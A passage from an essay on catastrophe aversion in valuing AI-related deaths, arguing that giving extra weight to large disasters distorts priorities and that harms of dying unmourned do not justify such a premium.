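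Catastrophe aversion can distort priorities much more. Suppose a regulator can either remove a 1 percent yearly chance of an AI accident that would kill 1,000 people or prevent 39 separate deaths a year. With an exponent of 1.2, she should remove the accident risk, even though this would prevent only ten deaths a year on average. With the same exponent, a 1 percent chance of the AI Last Day is as bad as 7.9 billion separate deaths, which is nearly the whole population.

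Someone might defend a premium as a remedy for numbness. If officials feel little difference between a million deaths and a billion, giving extra weight to large disasters could bring their decisions closer to what is justified by the number of people killed. But they could also correct for numbness by doing the arithmetic, which, unlike a premium, would not make them undervalue a patient who dies alone. The philosopher Carissa Véliz told The Irish Times that constant attention to frightening forecasts is itself dangerous, because scared people may give power to those who don't deserve it in exchange for a promise of safety. A premium that made AI companies' products seem even more momentous might have the same effect.

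A better reply is that if dying unmourned harms people, leaving that harm out is a distortion too. But this supports giving extra weight to deaths that leave no mourners, not to deaths that happen together. Nearly all the victims of the Remembered Tenth leave people who grieve for them, so their deaths would get no extra weight. The death of a man without family or friends would get it, even if he is the only person killed when an AI system prescribes the wrong dose.
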